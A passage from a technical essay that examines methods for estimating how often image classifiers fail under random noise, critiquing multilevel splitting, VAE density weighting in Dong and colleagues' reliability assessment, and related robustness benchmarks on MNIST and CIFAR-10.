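They trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 units on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran the estimator around ten test images at several radii. The estimator agreed closely with plain sampling where failures were common enough for five billion plain draws to find them. On MNIST, 250 moves per point gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10, which has about four times as many input dimensions, needed more moves. The estimator also agreed with plain sampling on the two-million-parameter network, which classifies CIFAR-100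 images. But memory limited N to 300 in that test, and the five million plain draws used for comparison can't check probabilities much below one in a million.

Zhao lists more efficient successors, including a 2021 variant of splitting and a 2023 method that uses the network's gradients to guide the moves. The gradient method needs access to the network's internals, whereas Webb and colleagues' version needs only the scores.

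### How much to trust an estimate of 10⁻¹⁹

Random error is the least serious problem. If the N points in each of the K rounds were independent draws, the relative variance of the final estimate would be about K(1 − ρ)/(ρN). For 19 rounds with ρ = 0.1 and N = 10,000, this is 0.017, which gives a relative standard error of 13%. With N = 300, the standard error would be about 75%, which is still less than a factor of two.

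The points are not independent, however, and nobody can check a very small estimate by counting failures among random draws. Webb and colleagues' small image networks processed five billion draws in twenty minutes. At that speed, it would take about 76,000 years to reach one expected failure if the failure probability were 10⁻¹⁹. People can trust such an estimate only because the estimator has performed well at probabilities billions of times higher.

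A more serious problem is that the chains may miss part of the failure region. Engineers call essentially the same algorithm subset simulation, and Kanjilal and Bect (2026) warn in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* that its chains can get stuck in one area and produce inaccurate probabilities when a system has several separate failure regions. Suppose that a perturbation set has one failure region of size 10⁻¹⁹ at the end of a long, gentle rise in the score, and another of size 10⁻¹² inside a small, steep peak. If none of the 10,000 starting points lands near the peak, later rounds will follow the gentle rise and produce an estimate of roughly 10⁻¹⁹, which is too low by a factor of ten million. Repeated runs would mostly have the same error, so close agreement between them is weak evidence. Increasing M shows whether the chains are moving too slowly, but it may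 not reveal a region that they all missed.

*SCARCE* (2026), a variant that measures closeness to known failures in a network's internal representation, states the underlying requirement that the share of failures among the points above a threshold must rise as the threshold rises. A steep, isolated peak can meet this requirement and still be too small to reach from any starting point.

Image classifiers probably have many separate failure regions. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) tried to list the dominating points of a digit classifier with only 40 hidden units, and described their number as "huge". Dominating points are the most probable failures in different parts of the failure region. If many regions are of similar size and easy to reach, the chains will still find a fair sample of them, but a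 tester has no simple way to confirm that.

Such errors often won't matter for the overall probability of misclassification. If one of 10,000 equally weighted perturbation sets has a failure probability of 1, it contributes 10⁻⁴ to the total. The total is then about 10⁻⁴ whether the classifier fails in each of the other sets with probability 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹². The tiny probabilities matter more when someone uses them to rank images or averages their logarithms.

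### Uniform noise and real variation

Every estimate so far also depends on the distribution of the random points. Uniform noise, the usual choice, changes each pixel independently. Real disturbances usually change many pixels together. For example, a cloud darkens the whole picture, and a moving camera blurs neighbouring pixels in the same direction.

A classifier could fail on every slightly brightened copy of an image and still have a negligible failure probability under uniform noise. For example, suppose a simple score adds up the changes in 784 pixels. An attacker who raises every pixel by the full radius ε raises the score by 784ε. Uniform noise raises some pixels and lowers others, so the changes mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 16ε. Brightening the whole image by half the radius moves the score by 392ε, about 24 times as much as the noise typically does. But the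 probability that uniform noise raises all 784 pixels by at least half the radius is 0.25⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻⁴⁷².

If one input in a billion has a different kind of disturbance, and the classifier errs on 10% of such inputs, the true failure probability is at least 10⁻¹⁰. That is a billion times the estimate of 10⁻¹⁹, even if the algorithm ran well.

Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, used natural corruptions instead of uniform noise. They tested ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on PathMNIST, which contains 107,180 images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. ResNet-18 was 90.7% accurate on clean images, but its probabilistic robustness was 77% under changes in colour saturation, 66% under defocus and 40% under motion blur. ResNet-50 was more accurate on clean images but scored only 41% under motion blur. They ran no adversarial attacks, so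 their results can't show how these figures relate to worst-case robustness. The results do show that a robustness figure is hard to interpret without knowing the type of corruption.

### Learning a pessimistic noise distribution

An assessor who doesn't know the real disturbances could look for the worst plausible distribution of them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, define robustness this way, as the lowest probability of a correct answer over a whole family P of noise distributions:

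$$\inf_{\omega \in P}\; \Pr_{\delta \sim \omega}\,[\,f(x+\delta) = y\,]$$

The family cannot include every distribution on the perturbation set. If it did, one of them would put all its probability on a single adversarial example, and the measure would reduce to worst-case robustness.

Wang and colleagues draw noise from a mixture of a few Gaussian distributions. A small network takes features of the image, its label or both, and outputs the mixture's parameters. Each draw is a low-resolution pattern, which they enlarge smoothly to the size of the image and squeeze into the allowed radius. They train the network so that these patterns reduce the classifier's margin for the true label. They then freeze the noise distribution and measure, on new images, how often the classifier withstands random draws from it.

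The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, counting only images that it classifies correctly without noise. The learned noise depends on both the image and the label. The attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which uses the network's gradients to take ten small steps towards an error.

| Radius | Correct under uniform noise | Correct under learned noise | Correct under PGD attack |
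|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 99.7% | 96.8% | 34.9% |
| 8/255 | 99.3% | 91.0% | 6.3% |
| 16/255 | 97.3% | 76.3% | 0.05% |

Switching from uniform to learned noise raises the failure rate by a factor of roughly 9 to 13. The learned figure is not a guaranteed minimum, however, because a limited family of mixtures gives a less conservative answer than the ideal definition, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. At the largest radius, going from 3 to 12 Gaussians lowered the figure from 78.6% to 73.1%. With seven Gaussians, removing the smooth enlargement step lowered it from 76.3% to 51.8%.

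The optimizer also evidently missed the worst distribution in the family it searched. Noise that can depend on the image and label should lower accuracy at least as much as noise that can't, because the dependent family includes every independent distribution. Yet with seven Gaussians, the classifier got 76.3% right under dependent noise and 73.3% under independent noise. A better optimizer would give a lower robustness estimate for the same classifier.

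The method also uses no real disturbances. It learns the noise from images and the classifier's weaknesses, which makes the noise pessimistic but not necessarily realistic. Wang and colleagues compared their figure of about 76% for the same ResNet-18 with results under mild natural corruptions. The network kept 74% of its accuracy under motion blur, 84% under salt-and-pepper noise, 97% under JPEG compression and nearly 100% under a change in brightness. Learned noise therefore predicted the effect of the harsher corruptions better than uniform noise did, but was much worse at predicting the effect of the others. On Tiny ImageNet, it was not pessimistic enough for motion blur, under which the network kept only 34% of its accuracy, compared with 53% under learned noise.

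### Training for one kind of robustness and measuring the other

Zhang and colleagues' detailed results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 appear to clearly show the earlier finding from PRBench that adversarial training usually improves both kinds of robustness. The first five columns below come from the benchmark. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks, run here at a radius of 8/255 (about 0.03).

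| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Robustness to uniform noise, radius 0.03 | Robustness to uniform noise, radius 0.12 | Approximate accuracy on all noisy images, 0.03 | Approximate accuracy on all noisy images, 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 93% | 45% |
| With uniform noise | 94.2% | 0% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 93% | 66% |
| With PGD attacks | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 84% | 80% |

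Training with noise gives no protection against a strong attack. Training with attacks gives better results than training with noise, even when the networks are tested on the type of noise used in training. For example, under Gaussian noise at radius 0.12, the attack-trained network scores 91.5% and a network trained with Gaussian noise scores 70.5%.

But the benchmark measures probabilistic robustness only on images that the network classifies correctly without noise, which favours the less accurate network. Multiplying by clean accuracy gives a rough estimate of accuracy on all noisy images, shown in the last two columns. At the smaller radius, the attack-trained network gets about 84% right and the noise-trained one 93%. The order reverses somewhere between radii of 0.08 and 0.1. An assessor who wants the overall probability of misclassification should also count the misclassified seeds,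 so for mild noise, relying on the conclusion that adversarial training gives better robustness can lead them to choose the wrong network.

The benchmark draws 100 noisy copies of each image. This is enough to estimate average robustness over 10,000 test images, but not to judge each image separately. The benchmark also reports the share of images with at least 99% robustness, and an image whose true failure probability is 2% would meet that threshold about 40% of the time.

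Robustness at one radius doesn't always carry over to another. Webb and colleagues trained an MNIST network to resist changes of up to 0.1 and tracked its failure probability around 50 test images. Robustness improved at a radius of 0.2, but at 0.3 it began to decline after about 20 rounds of training.

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, by Zhang and colleagues, shows that probabilistic robustness can rise while robustness to attack falls. Their method generates adversarial examples by a noisy gradient search and gives slightly less weight to the most extreme ones. Compared with ordinary PGD training on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, it raised probabilistic robustness at their largest noise scale from 77.0% to 80.6% but lowered accuracy under a PGD attack from 45.8% to 32.5%. On CIFAR-100 with a larger network, probabilistic robustness rose from 59.0% to 67.1%, and accuracy under attack fell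 from 24.0% to 17.3%. Together with PRBench, this suggests that some adversarial training improves both kinds of robustness, but that tuning it further for random noise can greatly reduce protection against attackers.

It's less clear why the method works. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the gain to the reduced weight on extreme examples, and removing the weights lowered the CIFAR-100 figure for the larger network from 67.1% to 64.0%. But the weights are proportional to exp(−0.001 × loss), so even a very large difference in loss, such as 10, changes a weight by only about 1%. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, removing the weights made no difference (59.8% with and without them). Some of the apparent benefit may be variation between training runs, and most of the rest probably comes from the way the method generates its examples.

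## MNIST and CIFAR-10: weights from the latent space, tests in pixel space

Adding a third input to the two-dimensional assessment would make it take about a week, and an MNIST image has 784 inputs. Even cells 0.6 wide, close to the widest that the separation between the digit classes allows, split each pixel's range in two, which gives 2^784 cells, or about 10^236. The classes in CIFAR-10 are closer together, so its cells have to be smaller, and a width of 0.2 gives 5^3,072 of them, or about 10^2,147. Dong and colleagues point out that so many cells are hard even to index, which a tester would have to do to sample them at random.

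Nearly all of these cells contain only static, so a tester can ignore most of them, but the few that matter are hard to find. Both main papers use the dataset and a variational autoencoder (VAE) to look for them, in different ways.

### Cutting up the latent space

Zhao and colleagues compressed the images to 8 dimensions for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, then divided the latent space instead of pixel space into cells. They ranked the cells by estimated density and tested only the densest ones. They took a sample from each of these cells and estimated how often the classifier fails in a pixel-space ball around that sample.

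| Dataset | Latent cells tested | ACU (unweighted mean) | pmi (weighted by density) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 170,000 | 0.1066 | 0.0365 |
| CIFAR-10 | 23,000 | 0.2381 | 0.2344 |

Weighting by density lowers the MNIST estimate by about two thirds and hardly changes the one for CIFAR-10.

A latent space is far smaller than pixel space but still has too many cells to test them all. Cutting each latent axis into ten slices between −3 and 3 gives 100 million cells in 8 dimensions for MNIST and 10^16 in 16 dimensions for CIFAR-10. If the codes followed the VAE's standard normal prior exactly, the densest 170,000 cells for MNIST would hold about a quarter of the total probability, and the densest 23,000 for CIFAR-10 would hold about a millionth. Real codes form clusters, which could raise these shares, while narrower cells would lower them.

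Testing only the densest cells also covers only the most typical images, and a classifier probably makes more of its mistakes on unusual ones. Because the cells aren't chosen at random, there is no statistical basis for extending the results to the untested cells.

The failure rates are hard to interpret because Zhao and colleagues give the separation distance and the radius in latent units but don't report the pixel-space radius of the balls. An average failure probability of 0.1066 would be alarming if the noise were imperceptible but unremarkable if it were heavy.

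The weight and the failure probability of a latent cell also refer to different sets of images. In two dimensions, they refer to the same set of inputs, which is why the sum over cells is exact. Here, the weight covers all the images that the encoder maps into the cell, and these can be far apart in pixel space if they differ in details that the encoder discards. The failure probability covers only the images in the ball, which are all close to one point, and the encoder may map some of them into other cells.

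MNIST has 70,000 images, so at least 100,000 of the 170,000 cells were empty. An empty cell has no human label and no original image to put at the centre of a ball, so the decoder has to supply the image.

### One ball for each image

Dong and colleagues dropped the latent cells and gave each image in the dataset its own ball. Their procedure has eight steps:

1. Train a VAE on the dataset and encode every image.
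2. Fit a kernel density estimate to the codes.
3. Look up the density at each image's code and use it as that image's weight, w.
4. Decode the code into what they call a "clean" image.
5. Surround the clean image with a ball of radius 0.3 for MNIST or 0.1 for CIFAR-10, and give the whole ball the original image's label.
6. Draw k balls at random, with replacement, so that the same ball can come up more than once.
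7. Estimate the failure probability in each of these balls by multilevel splitting.
8. Combine the results in a weighted average.

Step 6 has to draw every ball with equal probability. If balls in dense regions were also more likely to be drawn, the density would be counted twice.

The full list of balls is the sampling frame. Replacing some 10^236 cells with 70,000 balls makes the problem manageable, but the balls cover almost none of the images the classifier will receive. Two handwritten 7s nearly always differ by more than 0.3 in at least one pixel, since a slightly misplaced stroke is enough. A new 7 will therefore almost certainly fall outside every ball, so the method relies on the tested balls being typical of the space between them. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that how the frame is built can introduce bias, and they suggest checking it and rebuilding it if necessary.

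Dong and colleagues based the radii on r-separation, choosing values slightly below r, which Yang and colleagues measured as 0.369 for MNIST and 0.106 for CIFAR-10. The chosen radii are about three times as large as the ones researchers usually use for attacks.

This rule limits the distance over which a label applies, but it isn't based on how much noise a real camera adds. A radius of 0.1 lets every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image move by up to 25 of its 255 steps, which looks like heavy grain. In the PRBench results, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network withstood nearly all uniform noise at a radius of 0.03 but less than half at 0.12. Two testers who agree on the classifier and the operational profile could therefore get very different values of pmi by choosing different radii.

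Estimated reliability also fell as the radius grew when Dong and colleagues tested CORONET, a decision-tree model that uses 11 inputs to predict how severe COVID-19 will be in patients with cancer. Their estimate for this model agreed with plain sampling of 100,000 points, which is some evidence that the calculation works when there are few inputs.

### Following a handwritten 7

In an example with invented numbers, the encoder reduces a picture of an ordinary 7 from 784 pixel values to a code of 8 numbers. Many other 7s have similar codes, so the density there is fairly high, at 0.0004. The decoder turns the code back into a slightly smoother 7.

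The tester now lets every pixel of this smoother image vary by up to 0.3. A mid-grey pixel of 0.5 can fall anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, and the black background fills with dark grey speckles. Using multilevel splitting, the tester estimates that the classifier mislabels 2.3 in ten million of these noisy images.

Suppose the tester draws only two other balls, one around a plain upright 1 and one around an oddly shaped 4.

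| Image | Weight | Failure probability | Weight × failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 7 | 0.0004 | 0.00000023 | 0.00000000009 |
| Upright 1 | 0.0012 | 0 | 0 |
| Odd 4 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.000002 |

The last column adds up to about 0.000002 and the weights add up to 0.0017, so the weighted average is about 0.0012. The plain average of the failure probabilities is 0.0067. The odd 4 accounts for almost all of both averages, even though it has the smallest weight.

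### The weighted average and its uncertainty

Let p₁ to p_k be the estimated failure probabilities in the k balls. The estimate of pmi is then

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + \dots + w_k p_k}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_k}$$

and Dong and colleagues give its variance as

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{k-1}\left(\frac{w_1 p_1^2 + w_2 p_2^2 + \dots + w_k p_k^2}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_k} - \hat\lambda^2\right)$$

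The part in brackets measures how much the failure probabilities differ between balls. Dividing by k − 1 makes the variance shrink as the tester draws more balls. The upper bound follows from the mean and variance as before, and equal weights give the ACU.

Dong and colleagues call the first formula unbiased, which is only approximately true. Suppose the frame has two balls, one with weight 1 that never fails and one with weight 3 that always fails. The correct weighted average is 0.75. A single draw gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the estimate averages 0.5. With two draws it averages 0.625, and the average approaches 0.75 as the number of draws, k, grows. With tens of thousands of draws, the bias is usually negligible.

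The variance formula has a more serious problem, because dividing by k − 1 treats all the balls as equally informative. If a few balls hold most of the weight, the others hardly affect the estimate, and drawing more of them adds little. Statisticians often measure the effective number of draws as

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If the MNIST codes followed the standard normal prior exactly and the density estimate were perfect, this would be about k/3.2. If failure rates were also unrelated to density, the real standard error would be about 1.8 times the formula's value. More uneven weights would increase this ratio, and Dong and colleagues describe the MNIST weights as very unbalanced.

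The formula also leaves out errors in the densities and in the failure probabilities. Dong and colleagues assume these errors are negligible compared with the error from drawing only some of the balls. They defend this assumption for cases where k is much smaller than the number of balls in the frame and both estimators are fairly reliable.

The final MNIST estimates use k = 70,000 draws, which is also the number of images in MNIST. If the frame holds one ball per image, 70,000 draws with replacement reach only about 44,000 different balls. The same number of tests could have covered every ball once, which would have removed the sampling error. All the remaining uncertainty would come from sources that the formula leaves out.

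### Two datasets and two kinds of training

Dong and colleagues trained two networks for each dataset, one normally and one adversarially. The MNIST classifier has a single hidden layer of 256 units and 203,530 parameters, and they trained it for 20 passes through the data. For CIFAR-10 they used Deep Layer Aggregation, a network design with about 15 million parameters, and trained it for 50 passes.

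Adversarial training replaced all the training images with versions altered by PGD attacks of ten steps, each of size 2/255. These steps can change a pixel by at most 0.078 in total, unless the attack starts from a random point instead of the original image. The networks therefore probably trained on smaller changes than the tests allow, especially on MNIST, where the test radius is 0.3.

| Network | Training error | Test error | Balls drawn (k) | Estimated pmi |
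|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal | 0.51% | 2.35% | 70,000 | 0.0474% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 1.73% | 2.12% | 70,000 | 0.0177% |
| CIFAR-10, normal | 1.90% | 8.54% | 25,000 | 31.52% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 0.13% | 16.28% | 25,000 | 9.68% |

The example MNIST command in *ReAsDL*, the public code, runs multilevel splitting with 10,000 points and 250 moves per point. Dong and colleagues report average times of 0.43 seconds per ball for MNIST and 6.74 seconds for CIFAR-10. At these speeds, 70,000 MNIST balls take a little over eight hours and 25,000 CIFAR-10 balls take about 47 hours. Testing all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images would take nearly five days, which may be why they tested only 25,000.

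Adversarial training lowered the estimated pmi by a factor of 2.7 on MNIST and 3.3 on CIFAR-10, even though the test error on CIFAR-10 nearly doubled. This agrees with the PRBench finding that adversarially trained networks are much more robust to heavy random noise.

The pmi of 31.5% for the normally trained CIFAR-10 network needs careful interpretation. If the dataset represents the operational profile, as Dong and colleagues assume, pmi should match the error rate on new images, but the network gets only 8.5% of the test images wrong. The higher figure is closer to the failure rate in an environment that adds strong random noise to every image. That can be useful to know, but it doesn't predict how often the network will fail with an ordinary camera.

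### How the estimates settle

Dong and colleagues plotted the mean, the variance and the upper bound against k. The CIFAR-10 estimates settled as k grew, and pmi and the ACU ended up close together, which suggests fairly even weights. On MNIST the variance oscillated and the upper bound stayed relatively loose, which they attribute to the uneven weights.

Uneven weights probably explain part of this, but the MNIST estimates would settle slowly even with equal weights because failures are so rare. A failure probability lies between 0 and 1, so if its mean is m, its variance across balls is at most m(1 − m). The table uses this limit to show the largest standard error the variance formula could give for the normally trained networks, as a percentage of the final estimate.

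| Balls drawn (k) | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 460% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 145% |
| 25,000 | 0.9% | 29% |
| 70,000 | – | 17% |

The standard error reaches these limits when every ball either always fails or never fails. With equal weights, a pmi of 0.0474% would then mean about 33 failing balls among 70,000, and a sample of 1,000 balls would usually include none or one of them. The estimate jumps whenever a failing ball is drawn, then falls gradually as more non-failing balls are drawn. Uneven weights make the jumps larger, since one failing ball in a dense region can count as much as many others.

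For both normally trained networks, the ACU, which is the unweighted estimate, settled above the test error, which was 2.35% on MNIST. The weighted estimate for MNIST was 0.0474%, so the density weights lowered the estimate by a factor of about 50 or more. The MNIST result therefore depends almost entirely on whether those weights are right.

### Training images in the sampling frame

Dong and colleagues summarize their approach with a conceptual equation:

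$$\text{reliability} = \text{generalisability} \times \text{robustness}$$

Generalisability is how well the classifier handles new images, and robustness is how well it handles small changes to them. Since robustness can't exceed 1, reliability shouldn't exceed accuracy on new images. However, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network has a pmi of 9.68%, which means a reliability of 90.3%, higher than its 83.7% accuracy on test images.

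Dong and colleagues treat scores better than the test error as a sign of robustness. But robustness around a misclassified image only raises the pmi, as it did in two dimensions.

A more likely explanation is that the sampling frame includes the images the network trained on. The MNIST run drew 70,000 balls, as many as there are images in the training and test sets combined, and a comparison run with an attack tool covered all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images. If the frame also holds all 60,000, five sixths of them are training images, and the adversarially trained network misclassifies only 0.13% of those. Its error rate over the whole frame would then be about 2.8%, compared with 16.3% on new images.

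A pmi of 9.68% is plausible for that mixture once noise is added. It is too low for test images alone, unless the density weights are much higher for images that the network classifies correctly, and Dong and colleagues describe the CIFAR-10 weights as fairly flat. Fitting the density to the training images is reasonable because the fit needs as much data as possible, but the balls under test should come only from images not used to train the network.

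### The original image or its reconstruction

Dong and colleagues describe the centre of a ball inconsistently. It is the decoded "clean" image in their remark on mapping codes back to pixel space, but their conclusion describes the seeds as "original data-points in the test set". The instructions for *ReAsDL* don't specify the centre, so one would have to check the source files to settle the question.

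The difference matters because a VAE with so few dimensions produces blurred images. The VAE that Dong and colleagues describe for these experiments has only 41,899 parameters, about 360 times fewer than the CIFAR-10 classifier. A ball around one of its reconstructions contains blurred pictures with sharp, independent noise on every pixel, which an ordinary camera is unlikely to produce. A classifier trained on sharp photographs might fail on these pictures for reasons that never arise in use. On MNIST, the test could instead overestimate the classifier's reliability, since a decoder tends to tidy up messy digits, making them easier to recognize.

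Reconstruction error also weakens the argument for the label. Points in the ball are certain to lie within r of the original image only if the reconstruction error is smaller than r minus the ball's radius. This limit is 0.069 for MNIST and 0.006 for CIFAR-10, and it applies to every pixel. For CIFAR-10 it is about one and a half of the 255 steps in a colour value, and a reconstruction from 16 numbers will almost never be that accurate. On MNIST, moving a pen stroke sideways by one pixel can cause an error close to 1.

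In bad cases the decoder may draw a different digit. For example, a sloppy 4 whose code lies among the 9s could be decoded as a 9. The ball would keep the label 4, and the tester would count the classifier's correct answer of 9 as a failure.

A ball around the original image avoids these problems because the image is real, its label comes from a person, and r-separation applies to it directly. The VAE would then be needed only for the weights, and the decoder would not be used after training.

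The CIFAR-10 results suggest that Dong and colleagues used the original images. If they had used the blurred reconstructions instead, the adversarially trained network would have had to recognize about nine in ten of them through heavy noise, although it classifies only 84% of new, sharp photographs correctly. This evidence is indirect, and it would be worthless if the program used the classifier's own prediction at the centre of each ball as the true label.

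## What the density weights do to the estimate

On MNIST, weighting the balls by latent density lowered the estimated failure rate by a factor of about 50. Dong and colleagues attribute this to a very uneven operational profile. But they also assume the dataset is a sample from that profile. If so, common kinds of image already appear often in the dataset, so a plain average weights them correctly, and adding density weights counts their frequency twice.

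### The same frequency counted twice

The derivation that follows is original. It appears in neither main paper and uses only the method's own formulas.

Let Op(z) be the density of codes in operation, and let u(z) be the average local failure probability of images with code z. The target is

$$\text{pmi} = \int Op(z)\,u(z)\,dz$$

Suppose a tester draws k images from the profile and gives each one the weight Op(z). As k grows, the average weight approaches the integral of Op × Op, and the average of weight times failure approaches the integral of Op × Op × u. The weighted average therefore approaches

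$$\frac{\int Op(z)^2\,u(z)\,dz}{\int Op(z)^2\,dz}$$

One factor of Op comes from how often such images turn up in the sample, and the other comes from the weight. The long-run error is

$$\text{weighted estimate} - \text{pmi} = \frac{\text{Cov}(Op,\,u)}{\mathbb{E}[Op]}$$

where the covariance and the mean are over images from the profile. If the classifier fails more often where the density is low, the covariance is negative and the estimate is too low. This is probably the usual case, because a classifier sees few unusual images in training. If failures have nothing to do with density, the weights cause no long-run error.

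For example, suppose a classifier receives tidy and untidy digits equally often and fails on 1% of the tidy ones and 10% of the untidy ones. The pmi is 0.055. Untidy digits vary more, so suppose that their codes are spread over ten times the latent volume, which makes their density a tenth as high. With weights of 10 and 1, the estimate is

$$\frac{0.5\times10\times0.01 + 0.5\times1\times0.10}{0.5\times10 + 0.5\times1} = \frac{0.10}{5.5} \approx 0.018$$

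This estimate is a third of the true value, and drawing more images would not bring it closer. The tidy digits get 91% of the total weight even though they make up half of the inputs. An assessor could check for this problem without new tests by adding up the weights for each class and comparing the totals with how often each class occurs in operation.

The codes need to spread only 33% wider in each of 8 dimensions to produce a tenfold difference in volume, since 1.33⁸ is about 10. In 16 dimensions, 15% is enough.

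The factor of 50 for MNIST doesn't require an unusual profile either. If the codes followed the standard normal prior exactly, the outermost tenth of the images would each get at most a fiftieth of the average weight, and together less than 0.1% of the total. If all the failures were among those images, density weights would lower the estimate by a factor of at least 50.

On CIFAR-10, the weighted and plain averages were close. Dong and colleagues infer that the profile is flatter there. Under the covariance formula, the averages could also be close because the classifier's failures had little to do with density.

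Improving the density estimate doesn't solve the problem, because weighting by an accurate density gives the wrong result. The weighted average turns into the plain average, which is the correct estimate, when the bandwidth is so wide or so narrow that the density estimate is useless. With a very wide bandwidth, all images get nearly the same density. With a very narrow one, each image's density comes almost entirely from its own kernel, so the densities are again equal unless some codes coincide.

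### Data points in place of cells

A possible reply appears in a footnote, where Dong and colleagues write that the population consists of non-overlapping balls that cover the whole input space, and that the balls around data points are only the sampling frame.

Density weights are right for that population. If a tester picks cells evenly across the space, common kinds of image don't come up more often than rare ones, so the weights have to account for how often each kind occurs. The two-dimensional method works this way, and so does the first version for images by Zhao and colleagues, except that it tests only the densest latent cells, once each.

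A list of data points, however, does not represent the space evenly. If a cell has probability P, the chance that at least one of n images falls in it is

$$1-(1-P)^n \approx nP \quad \text{when } nP \text{ is small}$$

Pixel space has so many cells that nP is tiny for nearly all of them. A cell's chance of being on the list is then already proportional to its probability, the factor that the weight is supposed to add. The list would represent the cells evenly if nearly every cell contained an image, but for MNIST that would take more than 10^236 images.

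If the data points had been collected to cover the space evenly, the fitted density would be flat and all the weights would be equal, because the method fits its density to the same points. To combine even coverage with unequal weights, the method would need an evenly spread dataset for the tests and a separate one, collected in operation, for the density.

### Three schemes that estimate pmi

The general rule is to divide the density in operation by the density from which the test images came. If the test images have density q(z), then

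$$\int Op(z)\,u(z)\,dz = \int q(z)\,\frac{Op(z)}{q(z)}\,u(z)\,dz$$

so the correct weight is Op(z)/q(z).

When the test images come from operation, q equals Op and every weight is 1, so the tester can take a plain mean over the balls without an autoencoder. Dong and colleagues already report this mean as ACU. Given their assumption about the data, it is the better estimate of pmi, at least when the environment adds the same uniform noise to every image.

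The tester can also draw new codes from the fitted density, decode them into images, test the classifier around each one and take an unweighted mean of the results. Because the density already determines which images are tested, it must not also be used as a weight. This method requires realistic decoded images with reliable labels.

If the mix of images in the dataset differs from the mix in operation, the tester needs the ratio itself. The delivery van from earlier drives by day 90% of the time, and its classifier misclassifies 1% of daytime images and 10% of night-time ones. If the test set is half daytime and half night-time images, the weights are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for day and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for night. The weighted average is 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.019, which is the correct pmi.

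The table shows these schemes applied to the tidy and untidy digits. The fourth row shows the case in Dong and colleagues' footnote, where q is constant and the ratio reduces to a density weight.

| Source of the tests | Share that are tidy | Weights, tidy to untidy | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images from operation | 50% | 1 to 1 | 0.055 |
| Images decoded from the fitted density | 50% | 1 to 1 | 0.055 |
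| Dataset with too many tidy digits | 80% | 1 to 4 | 0.055 |
| Equal cells covering the latent space | 9% | 10 to 1 | 0.055 |
| Images from operation, with density weights | 50% | 10 to 1 | 0.018 |

The ratio can be estimated without estimating either density. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, describe a shortcut physicists use, called the likelihood-ratio trick. Here, it would mean training a second classifier to distinguish dataset images from images collected in operation, using equal numbers of each. If this classifier gives an image a probability c of coming from operation, the image's weight is c/(1 − c), so a probability of 0.8 gives a weight of 4. The operational images need no labels. However, weighting can't make up for a kind of image that the dataset lacks entirely.

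### Uneven weights and the margin of error

In the example with weights of 10 and 1, the effective number of draws is about 60% of k. If failure rates were unrelated to density, the true standard error would therefore be about 1.3 times what the published variance formula gives.

But failure rates are related to density in this example, and the formula errs in the other direction. The heavily weighted balls all have failure probabilities close to the weighted average, so it hardly matters which of them the tester draws. The formula gives a standard error of 0.026/√k, while the true sampling error is about 0.015/√k. A suitable formula for large k squares the weights:

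$$\text{variance} \approx \frac{\sum_i w_i^2\,(u_i-\hat\lambda)^2}{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}$$

Here u_i is the failure probability in ball i, w_i is its weight and λ̂ is the weighted average.

Correcting the variance would still leave the upper bound unsafe. With 10,000 draws, the published formula gives a 97.5% upper bound of 0.0187, but the true pmi is 0.055. The bound accounts for sampling error around the value that the weighted average approaches, but that value differs from the true pmi.

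### Density depends on the encoder's coordinates

Density is probability per unit of volume, and the encoder determines how much latent volume each kind of image takes up. A kind of image can therefore have low density because it is rare or because the encoder spreads out its codes. In the example, tidy and untidy digits are equally common, but their densities differ by a factor of ten.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, examine this problem with the change-of-variables formula. If an invertible function g converts each code z into a new code g(z), the new density is

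$$p_{\text{new}}(g(z)) = \frac{p_{\text{old}}(z)}{|\det J_g(z)|}$$

The denominator is the factor by which g stretches the volume near z. Stretching a region by 33% along each of 8 axes lowers its density about tenfold, even though it still contains the codes of the same images. A decoder that first undoes the stretch produces the same reconstructions. The KL penalty in a VAE's training limits how codes can be arranged, but it doesn't make their density match how common the images are.

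Le Lan and Dinh show that re-coding the points can make almost any density uniform. The re-coding replaces the first coordinate with its cumulative probability, then replaces each later coordinate with its cumulative probability given the earlier ones. Other re-codings can give the points any chosen densities, even ones that reverse the original ranking. For anomaly detection, the subject of their paper, this means that even a perfect density model can't determine by itself which points are anomalous.

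In a reliability assessment, this result means that re-coding could move the density-weighted estimate almost anywhere between the lowest and highest failure probabilities in the sample, even if the classifier and images stay the same. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such extreme codings. To measure how much the estimate varies in practice, an assessor could train several VAEs from different random starting points and compare the results.

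The plain mean doesn't have this problem because it uses no density. Invertible re-coding doesn't change weights of the form Op/q either, since stretching a region divides both densities by the same factor.

### Equal pixel balls, unequal latent volumes

In two dimensions, all the cells have the same area, so their densities alone give the right relative weights. The balls around images also have equal volumes in pixel space, but the encoder can map them to latent regions of very different sizes.

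Khan and Storkey (2023), in *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry*, give a way to measure this. Let J be the matrix of rates at which the code's coordinates change as each pixel changes. If the encoder outputs a single code, a small change η in the image moves the code by a squared distance of approximately

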